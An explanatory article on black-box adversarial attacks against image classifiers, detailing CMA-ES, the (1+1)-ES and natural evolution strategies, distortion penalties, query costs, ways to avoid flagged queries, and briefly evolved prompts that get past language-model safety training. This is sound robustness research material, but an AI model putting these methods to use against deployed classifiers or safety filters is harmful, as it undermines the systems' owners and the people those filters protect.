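# Evolution strategies for generating adversarial images: CMA-ES, the distortion penalty and warm starts

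## Adversarial images and search without gradients

An adversarial image is a picture with a small alteration that makes an image classifier mislabel it, although the classifier labelled the original correctly. Often a person cannot tell the two pictures apart. The classifier is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on very many weights set in training. The array of pixel changes is called the perturbation and written δ, so the adversarial version of a picture x is x + δ.

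An attacker who has the model's weights can find a suitable δ using the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel. Otherwise, the attacker has to submit altered images and rely on the model's outputs. Evolution strategies do this by sampling a batch of candidates, ranking them, and sampling again closer to the better ones. The best known is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which also learns the shape and scale of the distribution it samples from.

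The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They altered photographs that AlexNet, an early deep network for labelling photographs, had classified correctly, so that it labelled a set of unrelated pictures as ostriches. Over 64 examples the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Such misclassified images are close to the originals but rare, so finding them takes a search. On handwritten digits, perturbations averaging 0.058 brought one small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 left its error at 0%.

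### Measuring the change and the error

Suppose an image x has four grey pixels (n = 4), each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It shows a cat, and a classifier gives it the probabilities cat 0.70, dog 0.20 and fox 0.10. Adding δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) changes the probabilities to cat 0.40, dog 0.45 and fox 0.15. Dog is now the most probable label, so x + δ is an adversarial image.

An untargeted attack searches for any wrong label, so it has succeeded here. A targeted attack searches for one particular wrong label, so an attack aimed at "dog" has also succeeded, while one aimed at "fox" has failed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the untargeted attack as weaker because an attacker can run a targeted attack for each wrong label and keep the result closest to the original image.

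The size of δ is the distortion, and researchers measure it in several ways:

- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.04.
- The mean squared pixel error is the average of the squared changes: (0.0009 + 0.0016) / 4 = 0.000625. This is the square of the L2 norm divided by n.

On a full-sized picture, these measures can rank two changes in opposite order. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels holds 268,203 numbers, three per pixel. Shifting every number by 0.05 gives an L∞ norm of 0.05 and an L2 norm of about 26. Turning a single black pixel white raises the L∞ norm to its maximum of 1, but the L2 norm is only 1.7. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such norm matches human perception perfectly. The mean squared error of the same change is also 65,025 times larger on a pixel scale from 0 to 255 than on one from 0 to 1, so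 distortion figures from studies that use different scales are comparable only after conversion.

The classifier's error is usually measured by cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a chosen class. In the example, the loss for "cat" rises from −ln 0.70 = 0.36 to −ln 0.40 = 0.92. A targeted attack minimises the loss for its target label, while an untargeted attack maximises the loss for the correct label or, equivalently, minimises the negative of that loss. The loss is more useful than the label because it can show progress even when an attack fails. In the failed attack aimed at "fox", the loss for "fox" still drops from 2.30 to 1.90, so this δ is a step in the right direction. Attacks must also keep the distortion low, commonly by capping it or by adding it to the loss with a penalty weight β.

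### With gradients, and without them

The gradient of the loss is a list of n slopes, one for each pixel value, giving how fast the loss changes as that value changes. Backpropagation, the procedure behind the training of networks, computes all of them in one pass back through the weights. Szegedy and colleagues used these slopes in a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS, which is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that a single step is often enough. Their fast gradient sign method sets

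δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

where ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value and "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope. As written, this raises the loss for the correct label; for a targeted attack one takes the loss for the target label and reverses the sign. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection, with ε = 0.25, a shallow classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong and a deeper network 89.4%. That is a large ε, though people can still read the digits. On a photograph, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, describe the usual refinement, projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps and pulls the image back inside the distortion limit after each one.

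Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. A linear unit in a network multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the average weight has magnitude m and every input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by εmn. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and the 268,203 numbers of the colour image above, the change is about 19. If the inputs change by the same amount in random directions, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical change is about 0.04 when the weights are of equal size. Real networks are not linear, so this factor of 500 is only a rough guide to how much the gradient helps and how much a search without one has to make up by trial.

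A tester most often lacks a gradient because the classifier belongs to someone else and is reachable only through a web service or a device. Some classifiers are also not differentiable, which *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) gives as a reason for using evolution. Sometimes the gradient exists but is useless. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) notes that a defender can mask the gradient by adding a non-differentiable element to the model. Gradient attacks then fail, and it becomes hard to know whether the model is robust or the attack is weak. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that seven of nine defences at one 2018 conference relied on obscured gradients.

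An attacker who doesn't know a classifier's weights can build adversarial images against a substitute network whose weights are known and hope that they also fool the classifier. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 93% with this method on commercial models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without querying them while building the images. The alternative is a black-box search, which uses only the classifier's outputs.

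### What the classifier returns, and what it costs to ask

Black-box searches differ in how much information the classifier returns for each query. With score access, it returns class probabilities or logits, the raw numbers from which it computes those probabilities. With label-only access, it returns only the winning label. Score access is also called "soft-label" or "score-based", and label-only access is also called "hard-label" or "decision-based". Some services fall in between, such as those that return the top few labels with a confidence figure for each.

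The difference is large in practice. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They used an L∞ limit of 0.05 and 1,000 images, or 100 for the label-only case. The last column below gives the cost at $2.40 per thousand predictions, a price they quote for a commercial image-screening service.

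| Answer to each query | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,500 |

When the classifier returns only a label, its output doesn't change until the image crosses into another class, so most small trial changes don't show which direction to search in. That is why the attack in the last row needs more than 200 times as many queries as the one in the first.

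A query is one image submitted to the classifier. Attacks are usually measured by the number of queries they use, because queries are the tester's limiting resource. Services charge by the query and limit the rate, and running the classifier generally takes far longer than choosing the next candidate. Counting queries also lets experimenters compare methods that ran on different machines. They often set a query budget, which is the maximum number of queries per image before the attack counts as a failure.

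A plain count of queries ignores whether the system flags them. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) points out that on a system built to catch bad content, a flagged query may lead to throttling or a suspended account, so it is worse for the attacker than one that passes. The paper's redesigned attacks made between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but in some cases they made many more queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that such attacks can need millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is a heavy burden in itself. The plain count is a reasonable measure for testers working on their own model or with the owner's permission.

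### Evolutionary search

The most direct way to approximate a gradient is to nudge each pixel value up and down and record how the loss changes. For Inception-v3 that means 299 × 299 × 3 × 2 = 536,406 queries before the first step, as Alzantot and colleagues calculate. Evolutionary search does not need a slope for every pixel value. It keeps a population of λ candidates, here perturbations, and computes for each an objective F, also called the fitness function, which is lower for better candidates. It ranks the candidates, favours the better ones and varies them to make the next population, repeating this until a candidate succeeds or the query budget runs out. Each candidate normally takes one query, so 20 candidates over 500 rounds take 10,000. F need not be smooth or have a known formula.

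The main families differ in how they produce new candidates. A genetic algorithm combines parts of two good candidates and then makes small random changes, called mutations. Differential evolution shifts one candidate by a scaled difference between two others and keeps the result only if it scores better than the original. An evolution strategy draws candidates from a probability distribution, typically a bell-shaped one around a mean with step size σ, and moves that distribution towards the better candidates. Roith and colleagues explain that the oldest and simplest evolution strategy has a population of one image, which it changes at random, keeping the new version if it scores better.

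### From fooling images to prompts and agents

The first evolutionary work in this field had a somewhat different aim. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015; first posted in December 2014) evolved images that networks labelled with near certainty although people saw no such object in them. Its algorithm, MAP-Elites, kept the best image found so far for each class. In each round it picked one of these at random, mutated it, ran the network on the result, and replaced the stored image for every class in which the new one scored higher.

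On a digit classifier, the algorithm took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked like static but that the network labelled as particular digits with at least 99.99% confidence. On AlexNet, the results depended on how the algorithm represented an image. When it mutated the colour values of 256 × 256 pixels independently, median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes reached 99%. When it evolved small networks that draw regular patterns, median confidence was 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. This was an early sign that the choice of variables can matter more than the length of the run.

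These fooling images fall outside the definition of adversarial images given above, because there is no original photograph x and therefore no δ to keep small. The search can go anywhere in the space of possible pictures and only has to find one that the network confidently assigns to the chosen class. A search for an adversarial image must also stay close to a real photograph that the classifier gets right, and these two requirements usually conflict. Fooling images show that a network can be confident about pictures unlike anything in its training data, while adversarial images show that it can be wrong about pictures almost identical to ones it classifies correctly.

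Attacks on real photographs followed within a few years. In 2017, Su and colleagues used differential evolution to choose one pixel and its new colour, with 400 candidates and at most 100 rounds. They changed the label of 68% of images from a version of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, but that version included pictures that were already blurred, rotated or otherwise damaged. On the original set, under tighter conditions, the success rate was between 23% and 35%. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which Roith and colleagues regard as the first such use, and Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. An attack using CMA-ES appeared in 2019, followed in 2024 by one using a simplified CMA-ES with access only to the classifier's predicted labels. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) moved the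 search from pixels to the inputs of an image-generating network, with success rates of up to 75%.

Much of the newer work has moved away from pixels. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) surveys image attacks alongside evolved prompts that get round a language model's safety training, evolved documents that mislead systems which look up their answers, and attacks on software agents. All of these attacks use the same loop of population, ranking and variation. Dong and colleagues are cautious about how much of the attacks' success to credit to this loop, because results also depend on how a study encodes its candidates, the objective, the quality of the feedback and the query budget, and studies often change several of these at once. A high success rate for an evolutionary attack may therefore come more from a small search space or a generous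 distortion limit than from evolution. Finding out requires a comparison with another black-box search under the same conditions.

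## How CMA-ES searches for a misclassified image

CMA-ES draws its perturbations from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution described by three quantities. The mean m, a list of n pixel changes, is the distribution's centre. The step size σ sets its overall scale, and the n × n covariance matrix C sets its shape. Each diagonal entry of C sets how widely one pixel's change varies, and each off-diagonal entry sets how strongly the changes to two pixels vary together.

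At the start, m is usually zero, so the cloud is centered on the original image. C starts as the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which makes the cloud a sphere.

The formulas below come from *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016), a tutorial by one of the algorithm's inventors. *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that can assemble more than 14 million variants of the algorithm, and its standard version still uses Hansen's constants.

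### Sampling and querying

One round of the search is a generation. It begins with λ random perturbations:

δₖ = m + σyₖ, with yₖ drawn from N(0, C), for k = 1, …, λ

Here N(0, C) is the normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C, so each δₖ follows N(m, σ²C). To produce yₖ, a program draws n independent standard normal numbers, scales each by the standard deviation along one principal axis of C, and rotates the result to align with those axes. The default population is λ = 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives 23 for a 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digit (n = 784) and 28 for a 32 × 32 colour image (n = 3,072). Hansen advises against using a smaller population. A larger one converges more slowly but is better at avoiding local optima, where every small change makes F worse although a better solution exists further away.

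The attacker then submits the λ images x + δₖ to the classifier and computes F for each one. F is typically the loss for the target label plus the distortion penalty. The attack can stop as soon as the best candidate receives the target label, as in *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2019), or it can continue in search of a smaller perturbation.

Some samples push pixels below black or above white. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are already black, so about half of the changes drawn for them would make them darker than black. Clipping the values keeps the image valid, but Hansen warns against using clipped samples in the updates. The updates assume that the samples came from the cloud, so clipped samples may make σ diverge or shrink too fast. A safer method is to query the clipped image, add a penalty to F for the amount clipped, and use the unclipped δₖ in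 the updates.

### Ranking and moving the mean

CMA-ES sorts the candidates by F. Writing y₍ᵢ₎ for the step that belongs to the i-th best candidate, it moves the mean by a weighted average of the best steps:

⟨y⟩ = w₁y₍₁₎ + w₂y₍₂₎ + … + w_μ y₍μ₎

m ← m + σ⟨y⟩

CMA-ES gives the candidate ranked i a preliminary weight wᵢ = ln((λ + 1)/2) − ln i, then divides the μ positive weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. For λ = 23, the preliminary weight is ln 12 − ln i, which is positive for the best eleven candidates, zero for the twelfth and negative for the rest. The eleven positive values sum to 9.83, and the best candidate's value is 2.48, so its final weight is 25.3%. The next ten get 18.2%, 14.1%, 11.2%, 8.9%, 7.1%, 5.5%, 4.1%, 2.9%, 1.9% and 0.9%.

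Since the weights are unequal, averaging these eleven steps cancels less random noise than averaging eleven equally weighted ones would. The effective population measures how much less:

μ_eff = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_μ²)

For λ = 23, the weighted average is about as steady as a plain average of 6.7 steps. Duwe, Münz and Hoos apply CMA-ES to images with the same population and weight formula in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, and give this number as 6.

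### The evolution path and the covariance matrix

The next step is to make successful directions more likely in future samples. The basic tool is the product yyᵀ, an n × n table whose entry in row a and column b is y_a times y_b. Adding a little of it to C stretches the cloud along the line through y. But y and −y give the same table, so a search that moves steadily one way and a search that moves back and forth along the same line would stretch the cloud equally. CMA-ES restores the lost information with an evolution path, a fading sum of the mean's recent moves:

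p_c ← (1 − c_c) p_c + √(c_c(2 − c_c)μ_eff) ⟨y⟩

The constant c_c sets how fast old moves fade. The square root keeps the path about as long as a single sample's y when the ranking is pure chance. Moves that agree make it longer, and moves that reverse each other cancel. The update of C then combines the path with the selected steps:

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) C + c₁ p_c p_cᵀ + c_μ (w₁ y₍₁₎y₍₁₎ᵀ + … + w_μ y₍μ₎y₍μ₎ᵀ)

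The term with c₁ is called the rank-one update because it can stretch the cloud along only one line at a time. It uses agreement between generations. The term with c_μ, the rank-μ update, uses up to μ directions from the current generation. The rank-one update matters most when the population is small, and the rank-μ update when it is large. The learning rates c₁ and c_μ are small because the samples in one generation are too few to estimate an n × n table reliably. If the rates are too large, the cloud collapses into a few directions.

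This version doesn't use the worse half of the population. Hansen's current default gives those candidates negative weights when updating C, which narrows the cloud along the directions that led to them. It still leaves them out of the update of m.

### The step size

C adapts too slowly to control the overall scale, so σ has its own rule and its own path:

p_σ ← (1 − c_σ) p_σ + √(c_σ(2 − c_σ)μ_eff) C^(−1/2) ⟨y⟩

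σ ← σ · exp[(c_σ/d_σ)(‖p_σ‖/E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)]

The factor C^(−1/2), computed from C before its update, undoes the stretching of the cloud so that the path's expected length doesn't depend on its direction. The path's length is ‖p_σ‖, and its expected length if the ranking were random is E‖N(0, I)‖, which is close to √n. If the path is longer than this, successive moves point the same way and fewer, larger steps would cover the same distance, so σ rises. If it is shorter, the moves cancel, typically because the search is overshooting, so σ falls. The constant c_σ sets how quickly the influence of earlier moves on the path fades, and d_σ, which is near 1, damps the change in σ.

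For n = 784 and λ = 23, the path p_σ mostly reflects the last 91 or so generations, or about 2,100 queries. Even a path of twice the expected length raises σ by only 1.1% in a generation, so a short attack depends heavily on the user's initial σ. Hansen's full algorithm stops adding steps to p_c while p_σ is very long, so that C does not stretch merely because the initial σ was far too small.

### One generation by hand

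The small cat picture from the introduction gives an example that can be worked by hand. The target is "fox", and its loss for the unaltered picture is 2.30. Suppose that the search may change only the first two pixels (n = 2) and that the loss near the original is 2.30 − 8δ₁ + 4δ₂. Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second then lowers the loss, but the search has no access to this formula, only to the results of its queries. It starts with m = (0, 0), σ = 0.05, C = I and both paths at zero. The default population for two variables is six, of which three have positive weights. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the loss alone as F and omits the negative weights.

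| Rank | y | δ = 0.05y | Loss for "fox" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, −1.0) | (0.075, −0.050) | 1.50 | 0.637 |
| 2 | (0.5, −1.5) | (0.025, −0.075) | 1.80 | 0.285 |
| 3 | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.050, 0.025) | 2.00 | 0.078 |
| 4 | (0, 1.0) | (0, 0.050) | 2.50 | none |
| 5 | (−1.0, −0.5) | (−0.050, −0.025) | 2.60 | none |
| 6 | (−0.5, 1.0) | (−0.025, 0.050) | 2.70 | none |

**Mean.** The weighted average of the top three steps is ⟨y⟩ = (1.18, −1.02), so the mean moves from (0, 0) to (0.059, −0.051), where the loss is 1.62. This move is within about 15 degrees of the right direction, although the search has not measured a slope.

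**Covariance.** For n = 2, the default constants are c_c = 0.625, c₁ = 0.155 and c_μ = 0.058, and μ_eff is 2.03. The evolution path becomes 1.32 × ⟨y⟩ = (1.55, −1.35). After both updates, the diagonal entries of C rise from 1 to 1.25 and 1.15, and the off-diagonal entry goes from 0 to −0.39, of which the rank-one term contributes −0.33. The negative sign means that future samples tend to change the two pixels in opposite directions, which the loss rewards. The cloud is now about 1.4 times as long in the direction of the mean's move as across it.

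**Step size.** With c_σ = 0.446 and d_σ = 1.446, the path p_σ has length 1.85. This is longer than the 1.25 expected for two variables, so σ rises by 16%, from 0.050 to 0.058.

The next generation starts from a better point, with a larger cloud already stretched roughly downhill. These changes are fast with two variables, but with hundreds the constants are far smaller, so each generation changes C very little.

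### Only the ranking counts

CMA-ES uses the values of F only to sort the candidates. If the attacker replaced the loss in the table with 1 minus the probability of "fox", multiplied it by a thousand or took its square root, the order of the six candidates would stay the same, and so would the new m, C and σ. Hansen calls this invariance to order-preserving transformations. Because of it, the attacker doesn't have to scale F sensibly, and one candidate with an extreme loss cannot move the mean far. The drawback is that CMA-ES ignores how much better the best candidate was than the others.

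The invariance applies only to F as a whole. If F is the loss plus β times the mean squared pixel error over the picture's four pixels, with β = 500, the top three candidates in the table score 2.52, 2.58 and 2.39. The third now ranks first because it changes the picture less. Multiplying all of F by ten does not change the ranking. But if the attacker replaces the loss with 1 minus the probability and leaves β at 500, the candidate that was best at fooling the classifier falls to last among the six. This replacement would not affect the ranking if F were the loss alone, but here it shrinks one of two added terms, which has much the same effect as raising β.

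CMA-ES needs only a ranking of the candidates, so F doesn't need a formula. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) had people do the selection. Their program removed every candidate that the classifier still labelled correctly, and a participant picked the remaining images that looked most like the original. Salamati and colleagues state that the updates depend only on which candidates are in the top group and not on their order within it, which is true if the weights are equal. With the default weights, the first candidate in the table counts eight times as much as the third.

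### How far a sample lies from the original

The initial σ fixes the distortion of the first images that the classifier sees. While C is near the identity, each sample's offset from the mean consists of n independent changes with standard deviation σ. Their squares add up to about nσ², so the sample lies about σ√n from the mean in the L2 norm. For σ = 0.05, the value that Luo and colleagues chose, this gives:

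- 0.05 × √784 = 1.40 for a handwritten digit
- 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.77 for a small colour image

In high dimensions, the samples lie at nearly the same distance from the mean. With n = 784, about 95% of them are between 1.33 and 1.47 away. They form a thin shell around the mean, and CMA-ES practically never draws a sample almost as close to the original as the mean is. The mean squared pixel error of a first-generation sample is about σ², or 0.0025, regardless of image size, while the largest single change among 784 pixels is typically about 0.17.

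Most of this distance does not help fool the classifier. A random sample is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Only about 0.05 of its 1.40 length lies along the gradient, and that part is equally likely to point in the right or wrong direction. If the loss is close to linear around the mean, selection and averaging over one generation of 23 samples move the mean by about 1.2σ, or 0.06, in the useful direction. Averaging also partly cancels the random parts of the steps, leaving a sideways movement of about 0.54.

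Luo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On handwritten digits, with a population of 25 and no distortion penalty, their perturbations had an L2 norm of 1.46. If σ was still near 0.05 when the search stopped, σ√n was about 1.40, and a mean about 0.4 from the original image would account for the difference. On small colour photographs, where the same σ gives a σ√n of 2.77, the norms were 3.43 with a population of 25 and 2.83 with a population of 100. Much of the distortion in such an attack may therefore be the random spread of the final sample. To keep the first generation within an L2 norm of 1 on a 784-pixel image, an attacker needs σ below about 0.036.

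Hansen generally advises choosing σ so that the solution probably lies within 3σ of the starting mean in every variable, or setting σ to 0.3 times the width of the search interval. Applied to the full pixel range from 0 to 1, the second rule gives σ = 0.3 and produces samples at a Euclidean distance of about 8.4 from a handwritten digit, with enough noise to obscure it. The relevant interval is the range of changes that a person would overlook, which is much narrower.

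### The (1+1)-ES

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compares CMA-ES on image classifiers with two simpler algorithms that omit most of its components. The older one is the (1+1)-ES, the one-image strategy mentioned in the introduction, named for its one parent and one offspring. It generates a new perturbation δ′ = δ + σu from the current perturbation δ, with u drawn from N(0, I). If F(δ′) is no worse than F(δ), the algorithm replaces δ with δ′ and multiplies σ by a factor γ greater than 1. Otherwise it keeps δ and divides σ by γ^(1/4). With γ = 1.5, a success raises σ by 50% and a failure lowers it by about 10%.

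Under the one-fifth success rule, four failures shrink the step size σ as much as one success enlarges it, so σ holds steady when one attempt in five succeeds. Very small steps on a smooth slope succeed about half the time, since half of all directions lead downhill, but each gains almost nothing. Large steps seldom succeed. *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (Auger and Hansen, 2013) gives the best success rate on a round bowl in many dimensions as about 0.27, and describes one-fifth as a compromise between that case and a narrow corridor with impassable walls. Three groups introduced the method independently in the 1960s and 1970s.

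Auger and Hansen proved that, on a broad class of functions with a single optimum, the distance to the optimum shrinks at a steady exponential rate from any starting point and any initial step size σ. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) analyses how the step-size rule recovers when σ is far too small. A classifier's loss may not belong to such a class, so these results give reason to trust the step-size rule but don't guarantee that an attack will succeed.

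The (1+1)-ES appeals to attackers because it updates after every query, only needs to compare two values of F, and stores almost nothing. Like CMA-ES, it is unaffected by order-preserving changes to F. But it always samples from a spherical distribution, so it adapts its step size but not the directions in which its samples spread. It also has to wait for the result of each query before choosing the next image, whereas CMA-ES can submit a whole generation at once.

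### Natural evolution strategies

Natural evolution strategies, introduced in the previous section only as the method of Ilyas and colleagues, start from a different question. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, consider the average value of F over the whole cloud and ask how that average changes when the cloud moves. The average has a gradient even where F itself is jagged, and sampling can estimate it without any access to the classifier's weights. The key identity is

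gradient of E[F(δ)] = E[F(δ) · ∇ log π(δ)]

where π is the probability density of the cloud and the gradient is taken with respect to the cloud's parameters. For a spherical cloud, the part of ∇ log π that concerns the mean is (δ − m)/σ². Each sample thus votes for its own direction in proportion to its F, and the average vote is the estimate.

Ilyas and colleagues draw the samples in mirrored pairs, u and −u, which cancels the part of F that all samples share and makes the estimate less noisy. *Output Randomization* (2021) gives the resulting formula, which in the present notation is

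g = (1/(λσ)) · Σ [F(m + σuᵢ) − F(m − σuᵢ)] uᵢ, summed over the λ/2 pairs

The attack then runs projected gradient descent with the sign of g in place of the sign of the true gradient.

The third and fifth candidates in the worked example happen to be a mirrored pair, with losses of 2.00 and 2.60. Alone, they give g = (−6, −3), while the true gradient is (−8, 4), so the second pixel has the wrong sign. Adding the mirror image of the best candidate, whose loss would be 3.10, gives a second pair and an average of (−15, 6.5), which has the correct signs but the wrong magnitudes.

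The estimate is less accurate in higher dimensions. With 25 pairs and 784 variables, the cosine of the angle between g and the true gradient is typically about 0.18, compared with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.04 for a single random direction. Following even this weak estimate for many steps can be enough.

This method uses the values of F, not just their order, so taking the logarithm of F changes how much each pair counts, and one extreme value can dominate. Wierstra and colleagues address this with fitness shaping, which replaces the values with weights based on rank.

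They also point out that if σ is adapted too, plain gradient updates grow in proportion to 1/σ, so the search becomes unstable as it nears a solution. They use the natural gradient instead, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than how much it changes m and σ. The image attack avoids the problem more simply, by using a fixed σ and a spherical cloud.

The three algorithms are more alike than their descriptions suggest. Wierstra and colleagues complained that CMA-ES was effective but lacked a derivation from first principles, which later work supplied. *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) treats both CMA-ES and the (1+1)-ES as natural evolution strategies, with the (1+1)-ES restricted to a spherical cloud. For image attacks, the main practical difference is the covariance matrix. How useful it is depends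 on what there is to learn and how many queries are available to learn it.

### What the covariance can learn about an image

Neighbouring pixels are the most obvious source of structure. Meunier and colleagues draw on an earlier finding that the loss tends to have correlated slopes at nearby pixels, so brightening a whole patch often does more than brightening some of its pixels and darkening others. The covariance matrix C can represent this. If two neighbours each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, the standard deviation is 1.38 for changes that move both the same way and 0.32 for changes that move them in opposite ways. In principle, C could also link distant pixels, such as the two ends of a pen stroke, which a fixed grouping of neighbours would miss.

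The best C also depends on the curvature of F. Hansen argues that on a bowl-shaped quadratic function, the best C is proportional to the inverse of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. This makes the cloud long in directions where F bends gently and short where it bends sharply. Hansen notes that there is strong evidence for this but no rigorous proof. A penalty on mean squared pixel error bends equally in every direction, because its Hessian is the identity matrix times 2β/n. When this penalty dominates F, the spherical cloud that the search starts with is therefore already close to ideal. A learned C is most useful when the classifier's loss supplies most of the curvature and bends much more in some directions than in others.

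CMA-ES needs many queries to learn the covariance matrix C, which has 307,720 separate entries for a 784-pixel image. Under the default settings with λ = 23, c_μ is about 0.000016, so the rank-μ update needs about 1/c_μ, or 63,000, generations before recent samples supply most of the information in C. That takes 1.45 million queries for one small grey image, and about 22 million for 3,072 variables with the same population. An attack that stops after 10,000 queries has completed 434 generations, and its updates have replaced less than 1% of the original identity matrix.

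A single important direction is much easier to learn, because the rank-one update adds variance only along the evolution path. With 784 variables, it adds about 0.25% per generation for a path of ordinary length, and more if the mean keeps moving the same way. Hansen reports that on functions with one long axis, the number of evaluations needed to learn a nearly optimal C grows only in proportion to n. A search of a few thousand queries can therefore noticeably stretch the sampling distribution in the direction the mean has been moving, even though C still contains almost no information about how most pairs of pixels interact.

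A full covariance matrix C is plausibly the best choice for high-precision attacks limited by queries rather than computing time, as Meunier and colleagues suggest, but only if the search has few enough variables. With 100 variables and the default population of 17, the rank-μ update needs about 27,000 queries to fill C with mostly recent information, which a patient attacker could make. On whole images, practical attacks usually search fewer variables or learn only the diagonal of C, which also avoids storing the full matrix.

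## The penalty that weighs distortion against classifier loss

A search that ranks candidates by classifier loss alone has no reason to stay close to the original picture. The usual remedy is to add the distortion to the loss. For a targeted attack, the objective becomes

F(δ) = −ln p_target(x + δ) + β · D(δ)

The first term is the cross-entropy loss for the target label, and D(δ) is the distortion, in whichever unit the attacker chooses. The untargeted form uses the correct label's loss with its sign changed:

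F(δ) = ln p_correct(x + δ) + β · D(δ)

An extra unit of distortion is worthwhile only if it lowers the first term by more than the penalty weight β. At β = 2, for example, the first term has to fall by more than 2.

### From a constraint to a weighted sum

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to find the smallest δ, by L2 norm, that gives the target label while every pixel stays between black and white. This constrained problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised c|δ| plus the loss and repeated this for different values of c. This is the targeted objective above with c in place of β. The method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), but for a neural network it gives an approximation.

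They describe the repetition as a search for the minimum c that produces the target label. Taken literally, that leads to a c near zero, because a lighter penalty only makes the label easier to reach. The method needs the largest weight on distortion at which the attack still succeeds. Carlini and Wagner restate the step as a search for the constant that gives the closest adversarial image. Their own attack puts the constant on the classifier term and minimises D + c · f, where f is a loss that falls to zero when the attack succeeds. Their c therefore corresponds to 1/β, so using the smallest c that works, as they advise, means using the largest β that works.

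They tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on handwritten digits. In terms of β, the attack rarely succeeded above 10 and always succeeded below 1, though with more distortion than necessary. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a distortion within 5% of the best found with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. They think a heavy classifier term makes the search greedy, so its first steps reduce that term as fast as possible regardless of distortion, which leads to a worse solution.

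Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of bisection, with 10,000 gradient steps in each. An attacker without gradients who repeated a 10,000-query search 20 times would need 200,000 queries for one image. Because the attacker knows δ, they can store each candidate's loss and distortion separately and re-rank old candidates under a new β without further queries. Re-ranking shows whether the new weight would have changed the order of those candidates, but not which candidates the search would have drawn next.

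### How β changes the ranking

Suppose a classifier classifies a 784-pixel handwritten digit as "4" and the target is "9". The table gives four invented candidates and their values of F when D is the L2 norm, with the lowest F for each β in bold.

| Candidate | L2 norm | P("9") | P("4") | Loss for "9" | F at β = 0.5 | F at β = 1 | F at β = 2 | F at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (unchanged) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.91 | **3.91** |
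| B | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.61 | 2.01 | 2.41 | **3.21** | 4.81 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.30 | **2.00** | 3.40 | 6.20 |
| D | 2.4 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.05 | **1.25** | 2.45 | 4.85 | 9.65 |

Only C and D fool the classifier, and C does so with less distortion. C ranks first when β is between 0.55 and 1.69. D ranks first below that range, B between 1.69 and 2.88, and A, the unchanged picture, above 2.88. D is needlessly distorted, and the classifier still labels B as "4". The rest of the ranking also matters because CMA-ES moves its mean towards the better half of the candidates. The order is C, B, D, A at β = 1 and B, C, A, D at β = 2. The useful range of β depends on how fast the loss falls with distance, so it differs from image to image.

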